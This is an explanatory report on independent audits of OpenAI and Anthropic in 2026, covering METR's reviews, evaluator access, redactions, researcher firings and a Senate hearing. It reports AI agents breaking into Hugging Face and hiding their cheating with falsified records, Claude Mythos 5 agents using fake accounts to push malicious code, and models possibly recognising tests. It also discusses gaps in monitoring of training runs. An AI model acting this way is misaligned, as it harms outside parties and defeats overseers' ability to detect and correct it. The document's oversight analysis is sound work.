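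In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can sample the checkpoints and read the monitoring records. The investigators in August had no remit to examine training, so this assessment will cover some of what they could not. It may not explain the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, though, because OpenAI could have trained that model in a different run.

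Goodfire's job is to study the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does not count as an outside check on the company. Transluce is the fourth assessor. OpenAI says all the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

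Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention the pledge. Companies that signed the accord promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which OpenAI has now plausibly done. Altman's pledge goes much further, and providing selected records for a fixed project does not fulfill it. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still widen access.

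### Agreeing with Anthropic's conclusions but not its evidence

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk in question was low but criticised how Anthropic had reached or presented that judgement.

METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that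 anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

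Anthropic had the right to veto this review or to redact any part of it, and did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, without the broader access that Anthropic announced that month.

The November assessment had far better access and much heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

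METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

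Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help its competitors do the same. But the public can see only the conclusion and a minority of the best evidence for it. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different figure.

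METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. These terms look broader than the ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, in October, which limit redactions to narrow categories. The difference probably arose because the assessment began in August under older terms, so METR's next major report from inside Anthropic will be a better test of the new ones.

The October and November reviews also suggest that a company's formal rights don't reliably predict how much readers will learn. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but left it intact, perhaps because the reviewers had seen little that a competitor could use. Evaluators with deeper access learn more secrets, so the company has more to remove.

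### What a reader can still check

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

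Outsiders can roughly check the last figure because many developers publish benchmark scores. They could fit one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to the later ones, then see how much the ratio between the two rates changes when a few models or tests are left out. Outsiders don't have access to the internal scores, the interviews or the data on unreleased models.

METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't weigh themselves, and treat a conclusion more cautiously if most of its support is withheld.

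In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

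The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. The wording matters because of what METR concluded in its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. No outsider could have found the difference in wording without access to the private report.

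### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Outside investigators rely on employees who are willing to explain what the records mean. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

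OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation confirmed three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what the information was.

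The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' open letter of 8 October, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

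Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak's job was to talk to METR and he also told METR something OpenAI had not cleared. The messages and the company's rules at the time would probably settle most of the dispute, but neither side has published them.

Whoever is right about the firings, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three as writing that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". That is their impression, and nobody has measured it. But an engineer might understandably hesitate now to tell an evaluator about an ignored alert, particularly without knowing which disclosures are allowed. California's whistleblower protections may not help, because they cover disclosures to public authorities and to certain people within the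 company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

A company can make employees less afraid to speak to evaluators, and still keep its secrets, by stating in writing what staff may discuss, as Anthropic did for the four incidents. Evaluators should still ask how many people declined to speak and whether managers attended the interviews, and publish the answers.

### Accepting a finding, promising a fix and verifying it

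Companies' responses to outside findings can sound alike even when they have done very different things.

Anthropic accepted UK AISI's finding that agents running Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during one of the institute's hacking tests. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs and examines all nine transcripts. Anthropic's acceptance was useful because it settled whether the behaviour occurred, but it did not change the model.

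METR reports that in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This claim is specific enough to check, but so far it rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of the monitoring, which could test the claim.

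The best example of a verified fix comes from an older and simpler technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three companies' products for *Gender Shades* (2018) and found that all three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies' updated products with the same photographs. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%, and the other two companies had also improved a lot.

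Tests of frontier models are harder to interpret than Raji and Buolamwini's tests of face classifiers, because a face classifier cannot recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests, but they disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have improved through training, or they may have become better at recognising tests.

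### Reactions to the Hugging Face report

News coverage brought the main findings of the METR and Redwood report to a wide audience but left out some of the uncertainty. By October, Chan's story for the Associated Press covered the attack in one sentence, which said the agents broke into Hugging Face "to obtain information needed for a task". That is a fair summary for a story about something else, but it omits that OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the agents' goal.

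Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presents the November assessment of Anthropic more broadly and confidently than METR did. It opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and was much less certain.

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation mostly praised the investigators but objected to the terms they worked under. They argued that three people were too few and that a one-week period was too short when agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some complained that OpenAI could advertise an independent investigation while controlling the questions and the redactions. Others worried about using one of the models involved to read the transcripts.

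Most of these criticisms are correct, and the investigators had already disclosed the facts behind them. It is harder to say whether they should have refused the terms. If they had, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what happened inside the company, without the falsified records or the competing explanation of motive. But a company can point to a limited inquiry as proof that it has been investigated, which relieves some of the pressure on it to allow a better one.

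So far the pressure has not gone away. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and within three months Anthropic had given up its veto and OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine a training run. Further incidents and the White House accord also pushed the companies this way, so the August investigation should not get all the credit. Still, the record since August gives some support to accepting imperfect access early, as long as investigators state its limits as plainly as these did.

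### Congress asks questions

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information after the attack (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Legislation moved more slowly, and the Senate was still on its summer break when news of the German wiki incident broke in early September (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

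A Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to the chairman, Josh Hawley, so senators heard about events inside OpenAI mainly from outsiders. METR's president, Chris Painter, described the attack and the days the agents spent trying to conceal their cheating. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

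Lawmakers at the hearing depended heavily on the voluntary investigation. Painter could give the senators detailed figures because OpenAI had let METR see the transcripts, but he could not have given the same detail about the subjects OpenAI had excluded. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also pointed out that companies may never disclose many of their incidents, so policymakers do not know how common they are.

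The other witnesses discussed issues beyond this incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked for independent evaluations throughout development and for developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways that people could not fully understand. Losing readable reasoning would be a serious setback for investigators, since much of the evidence on motive in the Hugging Face case came from chains of thought.

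Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, also testified. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he explained that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. He left in 2024, before this attack. Former employees like him can describe a company's culture, but they can't say much about an incident that happened after they left.

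The senators disagreed about what to do. Hawley favoured making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might apply, but would produce confusing cases. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate without control.

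Under strict liability, a victim would have to show that a developer's agents caused the harm, but would no longer have to show that the developer had been careless. The developer's internal warnings would matter less in court, although they would still matter to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

A lawsuit could also bring out evidence. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the Hugging Face attack broke the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". If the court lets the case proceed, the group could demand documents and question witnesses through the court.

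### What the public thinks

Americans were sceptical of AI companies well before the Hugging Face attack. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, about 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a May 2025 survey of roughly 3,000 US adults by Gallup and Bentley University, about 31% said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023.

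In another survey that spring, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked more than 3,000 US adults who should test the safety of AI systems. About 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies. This is strong support for independent testing, but the question didn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether those respondents would accept an investigation in which the company sets the questions and can edit the report.

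None of these surveys can show how people reacted to the events of 2026. Comparing them with a newer poll would not isolate the effect of METR's findings either, because the public heard about the attack, OpenAI's own report and several other incidents within a few months. A researcher could measure that effect more directly by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, such as the company's account alone, with an outside report, or with a heavily redacted outside report.

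In the nearest published work, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label certifying an AI system made them more willing to trust and use it. The label conveyed only a positive assessment, so the result reveals little about how people respond to a critical report. The result is also slightly worrying, because a label can raise trust even if the audit behind it was poor.

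Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* provides better evidence that audits can change what companies do. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not examined. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were about 31% and 23%, much higher than those of the three companies named in the first audit. This suggests that public criticism made a difference, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos with these photographs before, and the named companies may have improved mainly on the kind of images they knew the auditors would use.

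There seems to be no comparable study of frontier developers. Such a study would need a list of problems that outsiders found, the date each company learned of them, and a later test of whether each problem was still present. It would also need similar problems that no outsider had reported, for comparison, since companies fix many faults without prompting.
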